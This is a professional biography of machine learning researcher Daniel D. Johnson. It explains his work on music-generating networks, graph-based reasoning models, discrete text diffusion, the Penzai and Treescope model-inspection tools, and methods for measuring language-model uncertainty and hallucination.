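# Daniel D. Johnson: a professional biography

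## Education, early research and the course of his career

Daniel D. Johnson is a machine learning researcher. He has worked on models that generate structured data such as text and code, methods for getting a model to indicate its uncertainty, and tools for studying how trained models behave. He worked at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, before announcing on 24 November 2026 that he was joining Thinking Machines Lab. The company's mission is to build AI "that extends human will and judgment", according to its *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026).

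Most of the earlier dates come from Johnson's home page. He received a bachelor's degree with a joint major in computer science and mathematics from Harvey Mudd College in Claremont, California, in 2018. From 2018 to 2019 he worked on applied machine learning at Cruise, a self-driving car company. In 2019 he moved to Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups and later part of Google DeepMind. He started as an AI Resident, a training post for new researchers, then became a Research Scientist and stayed until 2024.

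Johnson took up doctoral study while working at Google. On 15 April 2021, he posted on X that he would begin a PhD that autumn at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. He combined the job and the doctorate for about three years. On 2 December 2024, he posted that he had left Google DeepMind for Transluce.

It is less clear whether he finished the PhD. On his home page he uses the phrase "during my PhD" in the past tense, but the only degree he mentions receiving is the bachelor's. Chris Maddison, the Toronto professor whose group he belonged to, lists him as a "former PhD", as he does every past doctoral student in the group, without dates or thesis titles. The entry *Daniel D. Johnson* in the bibliography CSAuthors has a category for PhD theses and lists none for him, though such databases miss many. His doctoral study is evidently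 over, but no source shows whether or when Toronto awarded the degree.

### Two ways of composing music

Nearly all of Johnson's research concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, squashes the sum into a fixed range and passes it to units in the next layer. To train the network, a researcher runs it on examples, measures the error in its outputs, and uses calculus to find the small change to each weight that would reduce that error. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which also lets it write text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Johnson's first projects did much the same with musical notes.

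Johnson's earliest research began as a blog post, *Composing Music With Recurrent Neural Networks*, in August 2015, three years before he graduated. He started from the observation that moving every note of a tune up by the same amount leaves the tune the same, whereas moving every letter of "hello" one place along the alphabet gives "ifmmp". Most music networks of the time had a separate output for each pitch, so they had to learn the same chord again in every key. Johnson instead ran a copy of one network for each note, with the same weights in every copy. Each copy received the notes that had just sounded within an octave above and below its own. He took the idea from image recognition, where a convolutional network applies one small filter at every point of a picture.

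Each copy was a recurrent network, meaning one that feeds its own earlier output back in and so has a memory. In most such networks the memory runs along time, which is enough for rhythm and phrasing. It does nothing for harmony: if every note decides for itself whether to sound, nothing makes the notes of a given moment fit together. Johnson's answer was what he called a "biaxial RNN", with memory in two directions. The first two layers ran forward in time, separately for each note. The last two ran across the notes at a single moment, from the lowest to the highest. At each note they took in the result from the time layers, along with whether the model had just chosen to play the note a half step below. A decision about G could therefore depend on the C and E already chosen underneath it. Written as a formula, the probability of everything that sounds at time $t$ is a product over the notes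 $n$:

$$p(\text{notes at } t \mid \text{past}) = \prod_n p(\text{note } n \mid \text{lower notes at } t,\ \text{past})$$

For each note, the network estimated the probability of playing it and the probability of striking it again rather than holding it. Johnson deliberately made the invariance incomplete by also giving each copy its own pitch, so that low notes could behave more like accompaniment and high notes more like melody.

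Johnson trained the network on a collection of classical piano pieces, using a rented Amazon server that cost 10 to 15 cents an hour. He judged the results by ear and found them "pretty interesting", but admitted that the network sometimes got stuck on the same chords for a very long time. The work became a paper, *Generating Polyphonic Music Using Tied Parallel Networks*, at EvoMusArt 2017, a conference on computer-generated music and art. In it, Johnson presented two versions of the model and stressed that it was given little information about music in advance.

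His second music project, on jazz solos, came out of summer research at Harvey Mudd. *Learning to Create Jazz Melodies Using a Product of Experts* (2017), written with Robert Keller of Harvey Mudd and Nicholas Weintraut of Rowan University, describes a system meant to generate melodies that have an interesting shape and suit the chords underneath. The system has a separate recurrent network for each requirement. The "interval expert" represents a melody as a series of jumps of up to an octave in either direction, and the "chord expert" represents each note as a distance above the root of the current chord. Both can also output a rest or hold the previous note.

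At every step each expert produces a probability for each option. The system translates both sets of probabilities into actual pitches, multiplies them note by note and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities that the two experts give to note $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i b_i}{\sum_j a_j b_j}$$

If the interval expert gives F, E and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the chord expert gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the products are 0.05, 0.16 and 0.05. After rescaling, E has a probability of about 62%, although neither expert gave it the highest probability. Multiplying lets either expert make a note unlikely by giving it a low probability. The method is Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2002. In *Taking the Product* (2016), Goree credited Johnson, a colleague from summer research, with the idea of using it this way.

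The system became part of Impro-Visor, an open-source program for learning to improvise, where it could trade phrases with a human player. Users could adjust how adventurous its playing was and how much weight each expert had. When Johnson and colleagues plotted the probabilities, the interval expert clustered around the last note played and the chord expert picked out particular pitches, as they had intended. The chord expert also seemed to have learned to keep track of note lengths, which they had not planned. Keller, an experienced jazz player, was the only judge of the music. He found that Impro-Visor's existing method, which used grammars (sets of rules for assembling melodies), still produced slightly better solos. The network's solos were sometimes less coherent, with occasional wrong notes and some phrases copied from the training set.

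### Learning Graphical State Transitions

Johnson wrote his most ambitious undergraduate paper alone. It is about how a neural network can keep track of a changing situation while it reads, and is unrelated to music. In *Research*, the annotated list of papers on his website, Johnson records it as an oral presentation at ICLR 2017, one of the main machine learning conferences.

In *Learning Graphical State Transitions*, Johnson (2017) used a graph for this, with nodes for things such as people, objects and rooms, joined by edges for relations such as "is in". Yujia Li, Daniel Tarlow (later Johnson's most frequent co-author at Google) and colleagues had already built networks that could answer questions about a graph, but someone had to supply the graph. Johnson's model, the Gated Graph Transformer Neural Network (GGT-NN), builds the graph itself from sentences and edits it as the story goes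 on.

Training depends on making small adjustments and seeing whether they help, which is difficult when an edge either exists or does not. Johnson therefore made everything in the graph a matter of degree. Each node has a strength between 0 and 1, which represents the model's confidence that the node should exist, and a set of probabilities over what type of thing it is. It also has a hidden state, a list of numbers in which the network can store useful information. Each possible edge has a value $C$ between 0 and 1.

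For every sentence, a recurrent network first turns the words into a list of numbers. The model then goes through these steps:

1. It updates the hidden state of every node in the light of the sentence. With an option called direct reference, information from a word such as "milk" also goes straight to the milk node.
2. On tasks that need it, the nodes pass information to one another along the existing edges.
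3. The model condenses the whole graph into a summary, giving most weight to the relevant nodes, and uses the summary and the sentence to propose new nodes.
4. For every pair of nodes it computes two numbers, $c$ for how strongly it believes a missing edge should be created and $r$ for how strongly it believes an existing edge should be removed. The new value of the edge is $C' = (1 - C)\,c + C\,(1 - r)$.

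If there was no edge, so that $C = 0$, the formula gives $c$. If there was one, it gives $1 - r$.

In one test story, for example, John picks up the milk, and the graph should gain an edge from the milk to John. He walks to the bedroom, which adds an edge from John to the bedroom. When he goes on to the garden, the model has to replace that edge with one from John to the garden, but it can keep the milk's edge because the milk is still attached to John. When he puts the milk down, its edge should move from John to the garden. To answer where the milk is, the model updates the nodes again using the question, passes information between them, condenses the graph and turns the result into a word.

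In early experiments, Johnson found that training the network on the answers alone did not seem to be enough to produce meaningful graphs. So during training he scored the network's graph against the correct one after every sentence, then put the correct nodes and edges in place before the next sentence. He had the correct graphs because the program that generated his test stories recorded where each person and object was.

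Those stories were the bAbI tasks, twenty sets of short, artificial stories with questions, which Jason Weston and colleagues had designed as simple tests of reasoning. With 1,000 training examples per task, the GGT-NN reached 95% accuracy on 19 of the 20 and 100% on eleven. It did best on problems that are naturally graphs. It made no errors in finding a path between two places, while a memory network, a rival design that stores sentences and looks up the relevant ones, got 64% wrong. The GGT-NN fell short of 95% only on a task about the relative positions of coloured shapes, where it got 34.5% wrong. Johnson attributed this to the model having to tell apart twenty possible objects and to the stories being very short, with two facts for every eight questions.

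The model had a lot of help, which affects how impressive these scores are. Without direct reference it passed 9 tasks instead of 19. The memory network also had help in training, from labels showing which sentences mattered, and it did slightly better on six tasks. The other systems in the comparison learned from questions and answers alone, so their scores are not directly comparable. Johnson also had to add to some of the graphs by hand. For a task about where an object used to be, he gave each object a chain of nodes recording its past locations, because the original records did not keep them. When he removed the chain and gave the model access to all its earlier graphs instead, accuracy on that task fell from 98.7% to 90.3%.

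He then tried the model on two processes with exact rules. The harder one was simulating Turing machines, simple abstract computers in which a head moves along a tape of symbols. A table of rules determines what the head writes, where it moves and which state the machine enters next. Johnson represented the tape, the head and the states as nodes, and the rules as edges between states. Each of the 20,000 training examples had its own rules, so the model had to learn to follow a rule table rather than memorise one machine. All the machines were small, with two symbols and four states.

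Johnson counted a run as correct only if the graph was right at every step. On new machines running for six steps, the length used in training, the model's accuracy was 99.9%. It fell to 90.4% at 20 steps and 80.4% at 30, or less than one mistake per hundred steps. The other process was Rule 30, in which a row of zeros and ones changes according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Accuracy on Rule 30 fell faster, from 100% at seven steps to 69.5% at 30.

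Because the model processes every pair of nodes, doubling the size of the input roughly quadruples the time and memory it needs. Johnson named this as a main limitation, along with the need for correct graphs in training. But a person can draw the model's graph and check it, while a memory network stores lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. He later wrote software at Google, also to make the inside of a model easier to read.

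Around the end of his time at college, Johnson and seven co-authors wrote another paper, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. According to Johnson's summary, it describes a method for separating several sounds picked up by several microphones and locating the source of each, on the assumption that sounds vary smoothly in time, pitch and position.

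## Google Brain and Google DeepMind: generating discrete data and opening up models

Much of Johnson's work at Google dealt with discrete data, mainly text and program code. Daniel Tarlow co-wrote several papers from this work and two later ones about uncertainty, *R-U-SURE* and *Experts Don't Cheat*. Hugo Larochelle worked with Johnson on program analysis and on learning from human preferences.

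The first paper by all three, *Learning Graph Structure With a Finite-State Automaton Layer* (2020), returned to graphs. A program can be drawn as a graph, with nodes for its parts and edges for how they fit together. Software tools often add more edges, for example from each use of a variable to the places that could have set its value. A finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols, can find such edges by walking through the graph from one node until it reaches an accepting state at another. Johnson, Larochelle and Tarlow replaced the fixed rules for this walk with probabilities that a neural network could learn. Their layer could reproduce existing analyses of Python programs. Training it as part of a larger network also made that network better at finding places where a programmer had used the wrong variable.

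### Diffusion for words

A diffusion model generates data by learning to undo a gradual, random corruption of it. With images, the corruption usually adds a little noise to every pixel repeatedly, until only noise remains. The trained model starts from fresh noise and removes it step by step. Gradual corruption is harder with words, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a shade of grey can. Emiel Hoogeboom and colleagues had already built a diffusion model for categories such as letters. Its corruption process swapped items at random, with every replacement equally likely.

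*Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (2021) turned this into a general framework in which the designer chooses which swaps are likely. Jacob Austin and Johnson were equal first authors, and their co-authors were Jonathan Ho, Tarlow and Rianne van den Berg. They called the models Discrete Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models (D3PMs).

A single step of corruption is written $q(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$, the probability of each possible word at step $t$ given the word at the step before. For a vocabulary of $K$ words, these probabilities fill a table $Q_t$ with $K$ rows and $K$ columns:

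$$[Q_t]_{ij} = q(x_t = j \mid x_{t-1} = i)$$

To corrupt a word, the program finds the word's row in the table and uses the probabilities there to draw the word for that position at the next step. It does this separately for every word in the sentence. Multiplying the first $t$ tables, $Q_1 Q_2 \cdots Q_t$, gives the probabilities after $t$ steps, so in training the program can go to any step without simulating the earlier ones.

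Austin and colleagues tested four main kinds of table:

- In a uniform table, a word either stays the same or changes to a word drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. This was Hoogeboom's version.
- In an absorbing table, a word either stays the same or turns into a blank, and a blank never turns back. This is also called masking.
- A Gaussian-like table suits pixel values, which have a natural order. A value is more likely to move to a nearby value than to a distant one, much as it would with ordinary image noise.
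- A nearest-neighbor table swaps a word for a similar one, using lists of numbers that another model has learned for each word. "Dog" can become "cat" or "cow", but not something unrelated.

Take masking, with the sentence "dogs chase small cats" and four steps. On the schedule that Austin and colleagues used, each word still visible turns blank with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/2 at the third and 1 at the last. If "dogs" and "cats" were the only words in the vocabulary, the table for the first step would be:

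| From | To "dogs" | To "cats" | To blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| "cats" | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| blank | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A word survives the first two steps with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. So halfway through, the sentence might read "dogs ___ small ___". But the draws are independent, so all four words survive one time in sixteen.

To reverse the process, the network takes the damaged sentence and predicts the original, giving a probability for every word at every position. What the model needs, however, is the sentence as it stood one step earlier. It works this out by combining the network's prediction, $\tilde p_\theta$, with the known corruption probabilities:

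$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \propto \sum_{\tilde x_0} q(x_{t-1}, x_t \mid \tilde x_0)\; \tilde p_\theta(\tilde x_0 \mid x_t)$$

Here $\tilde x_0$ runs over every word that could have been the original. For each one, the formula multiplies the probability that corruption would have passed through $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ by the probability the network assigns to that word.

With masking, at step $t$, counting down, the model fills each remaining blank with probability $1/t$, using a word drawn from the network's predictions. To write a four-word sentence in four steps, it starts with four blanks and fills each with probability 1/4, then each remaining blank with probability 1/3, then 1/2, and then fills whatever is left. Unlike an ordinary language model, it can fill in several words at once, but it draws those words independently, so if "ice cream" and "apple pie" would both fit, it may write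 "ice pie".

In training, Austin and colleagues compared each reverse step with the correct one, which they could calculate because they knew the original sentence. They also found it helpful to add a small penalty for predicting the original words badly when they used masking.

The framework also covers some existing models. BERT, a Google model trained to restore missing and altered words, is a one-step diffusion model. An ordinary language model is a diffusion model in which corruption blanks out words one at a time, starting from the end, so reversing this process writes the text from left to right.

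### Results in 2021

Masking clearly worked best for text. Austin and colleagues used text8, which consists of letters and spaces from Wikipedia, and the One Billion Word dataset of English sentences. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text using bits per character and perplexity, both of which are better when lower. Bits per character is the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the model's predictions, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

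| Model | text8, bits per character | One Billion Word, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.45 | 76.9 |
| Uniform | 1.61 | 137.9 |
| Nearest-neighbor | 1.59 | 149.5 |
| Ordinary language model | 1.23 | 43.6 |

The diffusion models used 1,000 steps here, and their text8 figures are upper bounds, so the true values may be a little better. An ordinary language model of the same size still did much better. The nearest-neighbor table barely beat the uniform one on letters and did worse on words, which surprised the team. Similarity in meaning seems not to help a diffusion model the way similarity in brightness does.

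The masking model's potential advantage was speed. With 20 steps instead of 1,000, it generated 256 characters in about 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary model, and its score worsened only to 1.56. Austin and colleagues described this as nearly 20 times faster, but their timings give a factor of about 4.5. With all 1,000 steps, the masking model took 3.4 seconds, much longer than the ordinary model.

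For images, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. The usual measure of image quality, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Trained in the same way, the Gaussian-like table scored 15.3, masking 41.3 and the uniform table 51.3. With further improvements, the Gaussian-like model reached 7.3, worse than the 3.2 of an earlier continuous diffusion model by Ho and colleagues. But it predicted the pixel values of unseen images better than Ho's model, at 3.44 bits per value against 3.75.

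None of these models could change the length of a text, because they could only replace each word with another word or a blank. In *Beyond In-Place Corruption*, a workshop paper from the same year, Johnson, Austin, van den Berg and Tarlow added insertions and deletions. The new models did better than fixed-length ones on a task involving arithmetic sequences. Those trained on text8 could also fix spelling errors without further training.

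### Text diffusion since then

Text diffusion has since become practical. In *DiffusionGemma* (2026), Brendan O'Donoghue and Sebastian Flennerhag of Google announced a text diffusion model that anyone can download. The DiffusionGemma Team made it by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary language model, to repair damaged text (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026).

DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). It starts with random tokens and predicts the correct token for every position. It then keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty, replaces the rest with new random tokens and repeats. It stops when its predictions have little uncertainty and no longer change, usually after about 12 rounds. For a single user on one Nvidia H100 chip, it generates about 1,480 tokens per second, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 with its own method for faster generation.

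DiffusionGemma is faster than Gemma 4, but its answers are somewhat worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, it scores 73.2% and Gemma 4 scores 82.3%. On the 2026 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, it scores 69.1% and Gemma 4 scores 88.3%. The speed advantage also depends on having few users, because at around 32 simultaneous requests, ordinary models start to produce more text in total.

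Uniform corruption had done much worse than masking in 2021, but DiffusionGemma uses it because it lets the model correct itself. Any token can change until the block is finished, whereas with masking, a word cannot change once the model has filled it in. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) also describes this limitation of masking, and traces a third option, mixing the two kinds of table, back to Austin and colleagues.

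The DiffusionGemma Team cite the 2021 paper among the works behind discrete diffusion in general, and cite it together with Hoogeboom's for the uniform corruption. Hoogeboom's came first, so Austin and Johnson deserve less of the credit for that method. They have a stronger claim to masking, since *Absorb and Converge* (2025), a theoretical paper, credits them with the first absorbing diffusion models. Another survey, *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), calls D3PM "the foundational framework" for the field.

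### Human preferences and the Dex language

Johnson also worked on how people's judgments shape a language model. Developers commonly show annotators two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers that would score well. They usually describe this as reinforcement learning, or learning by reward. *A Density Estimation Perspective on Learning From Pairwise Human Preferences* (2023), by Vincent Dumoulin, Johnson, Pablo Samuel Castro, Larochelle and Yann Dauphin, instead describes it as estimating a probability distribution. On this view, each annotator has an implicit distribution over answers, and their choices are evidence about it.

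To draw conclusions from those choices, a developer must assume something about how people choose. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B 75% of the time. If people choose answers in proportion to the answers' probability in the implicit distribution, A must be three times as probable as B. If they choose by some other rule, that ratio is wrong, and a model trained on it will give A too often or too rarely. Dumoulin and colleagues called this problem "annotator misspecification" and warned that it produces poorly adapted models. Collecting more comparisons would not fix it, because the developer would still misinterpret them.

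Johnson also contributed to Dex, an experimental programming language for calculations on arrays, the grids of numbers that make up most of a neural network. Dex checks that the parts of a program fit together before running it. Johnson added flexible record types, which group named pieces of data, and improved how the compiler works out types that the programmer has not written down. He also rewrote the language's pretty-printer, which displays code and data in readable form.

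Dex led to *Parallel Algebraic Effect Handlers* (2024), which Johnson wrote with Ningning Xie, Dougal Maclaurin and Adam Paszke, sharing first authorship with Xie. An effect is something a piece of code does besides returning a result, such as changing a stored value, and a handler defines what happens when it does. Effects normally occur in a fixed order, which makes it hard to run parts of a program at the same time. The team extended the theory to let effects run in parallel and wrote a working version in the programming language Haskell.

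### Penzai and Treescope

Johnson's last major software project at Google was for people who study models after training. By 2024, training a large language model cost so much that many researchers worked with models that others had trained. They might want to record the numbers passing through a model, remove a part to see what breaks, or change the model's behavior. But developers usually write a model's code to run fast, and it can be hard to see where to modify it. Several existing tools addressed this with hooks, extra functions attached at points the tool's author had chosen in advance.

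In *Penzai + Treescope* (2024), Johnson took a different approach and treated the model itself as data that the user can edit. He was the paper's only author, and he thanked Maclaurin for help with the release and Tarlow and Larochelle for advice. Penzai is named after the Chinese art of growing miniature trees, and it represents a model as a tree of simple parts. Each part either does one operation, such as multiplying by a set of weights, or organises the parts beneath it. `Sequential`, for instance, runs the parts beneath it in order. The tree contains every step of the calculation, so users can change what the model does by editing the tree.

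As an example, a researcher may want to record what happens inside a small network just after each layer applies its nonlinear function, the squashing step that follows the weighted sum. First they define a new part, here called `recorder`, that copies whatever numbers it receives to a list and passes them on unchanged. One line then adds it wherever it is needed:

```
pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Elementwise).insert_after(recorder)
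```

The line finds every part of the type `Elementwise`, which applies such functions, and inserts the recorder after each one. This produces an edited copy and leaves the original model unchanged. When the researcher runs the copy, it gives the same output as the original and fills the list with the intermediate numbers. PyPI's *Penzai* page gives a full version of this example. A researcher could also test whether the numbers matter by inserting a part that alters them instead of copying them.

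Johnson's tutorial uses the method to find induction heads in Gemma 7B, an open Google language model. These are parts of the model that help it continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. The user displays the model's attention patterns, picks out likely heads, then disables them or swaps in their values from another run to check that they cause the copying. Penzai also lets users make changes that are awkward with hooks, such as replacing part of a model with a linear approximation that is easier to analyse.

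Treescope, the display tool, shows a model as an outline that the user can fold and unfold, with the name and settings of every part. Arrays appear in the outline as coloured grids with a summary of their values, which makes it easier to spot anything unusual among millions of numbers. Clicking a button beside any part copies the code needed to reach it. For a Penzai model, Treescope can also print the whole structure as code that would rebuild it, including any edits.

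Johnson writes on his research page that the overall goal is to make it easier for researchers to start understanding trained networks and steering their behavior. The paper has no experiment testing whether the tools achieve this. The best available evidence is how much people use them, and they have used Treescope more than Penzai.

Penzai appears to be dormant. As of late November 2026, its latest version was still 0.2.5, which dates from 8 April 2025 and fixed only a broken test, according to SourceForge (2025). The package has attracted some interest, with 1,749 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by Cloudsmith's count.

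Treescope has not had a release for over a year either. The last one in piwheels' *treescope* list is from 8 August 2025. But it also works with models built in other software, including PyTorch, and other developers have adopted it. Flax, a library for building neural networks, uses Treescope in its display function, according to Flax's *visualization* page. depscope's *treescope* page lists about 656,000 downloads a week. Many of those are probably automatic installations, so the number of researchers who use Treescope is unknown.

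## Doctoral research at Toronto: models that know what they do not know

At Toronto, Johnson studied how to make a model report its own uncertainty accurately. His reason, given on his home page, is that people need to know when to trust powerful models "even if we can't directly verify their reasoning". He described the basic difficulty in a March 2023 essay, *Uncertain Simulators Don't Always Simulate Uncertain Agents*, where he argued that a model trained to imitate confident writers will spread its probability over several confident answers instead of expressing doubt.

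Suppose a language model has read many statements about the digits of pi, nearly all by people who had looked the digit up.

1. The model does well in training if it gives each continuation the probability it would have in texts like these.
2. The writers almost never say "I don't know", so the model gives that reply almost no probability, however little it has learned about the digit in question.
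3. If it hasn't learned the 2,506th digit, its best option is to give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%.
4. To write an answer, it draws one of the ten and states it in the same confident tone as the writers. Nine times out of ten, it is wrong.

In the essay's title, the simulator is the model and the agent is the writer it imitates. The simulator's probabilities show its uncertainty, but the agent sounds sure. The result is often a hallucination, a false statement the model presents as fact.

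In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly OpenAI researchers, put more of the blame on how developers train and test models, which they said rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Their co-author Santosh Vempala explained in a talk of the same name that current tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. He proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a 3-point penalty, for instance, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

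The two accounts are compatible. Johnson's account explains how imitation alone can produce confident errors, and Kalai's explains why those errors persist through later training that could in principle remove them. But a model can follow Vempala's rule well only if it has a good estimate of how likely it is to be right.

The probability a language model gives each word is a poor guide to what the model does not know. The Kempner Institute's *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) includes the example "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland". The lake is in Sweden, and a low probability on "Finland" is a warning sign. But a low probability on the last word of "Sweden has beautiful lakes" may only mean that "landscapes" or "cities" would also have fitted. Doubt about the country is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model does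 not know. Doubt about which of several suitable endings comes next is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the model knew everything relevant.

### Marking doubtful code

Code suggestions may not require separating the two, because a programmer wants to know which parts of a suggestion are likely to need changing, whatever the reason. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) presents a system that marks those parts using an existing language model, without retraining it.

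The system samples several completions of the same unfinished file from the model and treats each one as a program the user might have wanted. It takes one completion as the suggestion and labels every token in it SURE or UNSURE, looking for the labels that would be most useful on average across these possible programs. In a simplified version of the scoring, a SURE token earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user has to delete it. An UNSURE token earns 0.7, because the user spends time checking it, but loses only 0.3, because a user who is already checking can fix it more easily.

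If nine out of ten completions agree on a token, labelling it SURE scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and labelling it UNSURE scores 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.6. If only five agree, SURE scores 0 and UNSURE scores 0.2, so the system marks the token UNSURE. With these values, the system switches from UNSURE to SURE at 70% agreement.

The search is hard because a suggestion of 100 tokens has $2^{100}$ possible labellings and the completions don't line up neatly. The system finds the best labels for each completion separately, then keeps adjusting the scores to make the solutions agree. This is fast but doesn't always find the best labelling.

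Johnson and colleagues tested three uses: marking code that may need editing, cutting a suggestion short before it becomes too uncertain, and picking out the most relevant statements from a long prediction. On all three, the system gave a better balance of correct and incorrect predictions than rules based on token probabilities. But it depends on the completions reflecting what users want. If every completion contains the same mistake, the system has no basis for marking it.

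### Learning from pairs of answers

With a factual claim, it matters where a model's uncertainty comes from. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), which appeared at the ICML conference, Johnson, Tarlow, Maddison and Maddison's Toronto colleague David Duvenaud found a way to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part due to the model's own lack of knowledge. They did this by training the model on two answers to each question instead of one.

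They started from calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. A calibrated model's predictions may still be uninformative. A model that gives every coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated if all the coins are fair, but also if half of them land heads 90% of the time, the other half 10%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Flipping each coin once gives about half heads in both cases. Flipping each coin twice reveals the difference, because the two results match 50% of the time for fair coins and 82% for biased ones.

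The training data pairs each question with two independent answers. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. Johnson and colleagues compared this to a student cheating by looking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. Likewise, if seeing one answer changes the model's prediction of the other, the model lacked some knowledge about the question.

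Once training is over, the method no longer needs a second person's answer. The model computes the probability of its own answer $y$ to question $x$, then computes it again with $y$ shown as if an expert had given it. The two numbers give an estimate of the variance, meaning how far the true probability tends to be from the model's, squared and averaged:

$$\hat V(y \mid x) = \hat p(y \mid x)\,\big[\hat p(y \mid y, x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\big]$$

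For a coin that is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of heads, the first prediction is 0.5. After one head, the coin is probably the 0.9 kind, and the prediction for the next flip rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The estimated variance is the first prediction times this increase, or 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. This is correct, because the true chance is always 0.4 away from 0.5, and 0.4 squared is 0.16. If the model knows that the coin is fair, seeing a head doesn't change its prediction, so the estimated variance is zero.

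A model with second-order calibration also reports correctly how far its own probabilities may be from the true ones. To define this exactly, let $[x]$ be the group of inputs that the model cannot tell apart from $x$, and let $p(y \mid X)$ be the true probability of answer $y$ for an input $X$ in that group. For every answer, the model must get both the average and the variance right:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid X) \mid X \in [x]\big], \qquad \hat V(y \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}\big[p(y \mid X) \mid X \in [x]\big]$$

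The full definition also covers how the probabilities of different answers vary together.

The paper's main theorem is that ordinary calibration on pairs of answers is equivalent to second-order calibration on single answers, so a model with either property gives a predictor with the other. For any one input, the two answers are independent, so the chance of getting $y$ twice is $p(y \mid X)^2$. A model calibrated on pairs predicts the average of this over the group. Subtracting the square of the average probability leaves the variance of $p(y \mid X)$ within the group. Researchers can therefore use standard training methods and change only the data.

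The estimated variance also limits how often the model's probabilities can be far from the true ones. If a calibrated model gives a set of coins a 50% chance of heads, with an estimated variance of at most 0.0005, then at least 95% of those coins have a true chance between 40% and 60%. Johnson and colleagues also showed how to get valid ranges for yes-or-no questions from a badly calibrated model, by using a separate set of paired answers to correct its estimates.

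For long answers, they used a ratio as a measure of confidence:

$$C(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat p(y \mid x)}{\hat p(y \mid y, x)}$$

If seeing the answer makes no difference, $C$ is 1. If the model is calibrated, the proportion of "statistical hallucinations" among its answers is at most 1 minus the average confidence of those answers. A statistical hallucination is an answer that the source of the training data would never give, so a model that repeats a mistake its experts commonly make is wrong but not hallucinating in this sense. *Innovation* (2026) describes the same feature in an earlier theory by Adam Kalai and Vempala, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

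### Photographs, pi and a frozen lake

The first experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label, so a good method had to distinguish pictures that people find ambiguous from pictures that the model had failed to learn. Johnson and colleagues trained on pairs of labels and tested on 5,000 images. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture.

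They measured second-order calibration error, the gap between the estimated variance and the actual squared error. The table gives averages over eight training runs, and lower is better. SNGP is a network design meant to give higher uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among eight separately trained networks.

| Method | Original images | Harder version |
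|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with SNGP | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Pairs, with an ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Ensemble | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| SNGP's own estimate | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| Treating all uncertainty as epistemic | 0.076 | 0.521 |

On the harder version, the ensemble's actual squared error nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimate of that error stayed at 0.014. The eight networks were wrong in similar ways, so their agreement was misleading. The better pair model estimated 0.153 when its actual error was 0.150, and it was as accurate as the ensemble on the original images, at 94.9%. The pair models sometimes gave negative variances, which are impossible, so the team added a penalty to discourage this.

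The second experiment used a small language model trained on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of pi", with varied true replies. Early digits came up more often than later ones, so the model learned only some of the digits. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, its confidence was 0.094 in a reply spelling out "seven" and 0.53 in "That's an even number". Those are close to the chances of a blind guess being right, one in ten and one in two. Its confidence in "Sure, that's six" was 0.25, further from the one in ten chance of guessing a digit.

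The team sampled 120 replies for each of the first 3,000 digits. The hallucination rate was usually slightly below the limit that the theory predicts. When they discarded replies with low confidence, the rest had a hallucination rate similar to or lower than the rate with other common filters, including one that groups replies by meaning. But confidence was sometimes above 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, usually because the reply was garbled. The team therefore filtered replies by how far their confidence was from 1, above or below.

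In the third experiment, a model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake by imitating experts, who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would have led it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. With the confidence filter, it took shortcuts when the patch was visible and went around the lake when the patch was hidden, although its training data contained no unsafe crossings.

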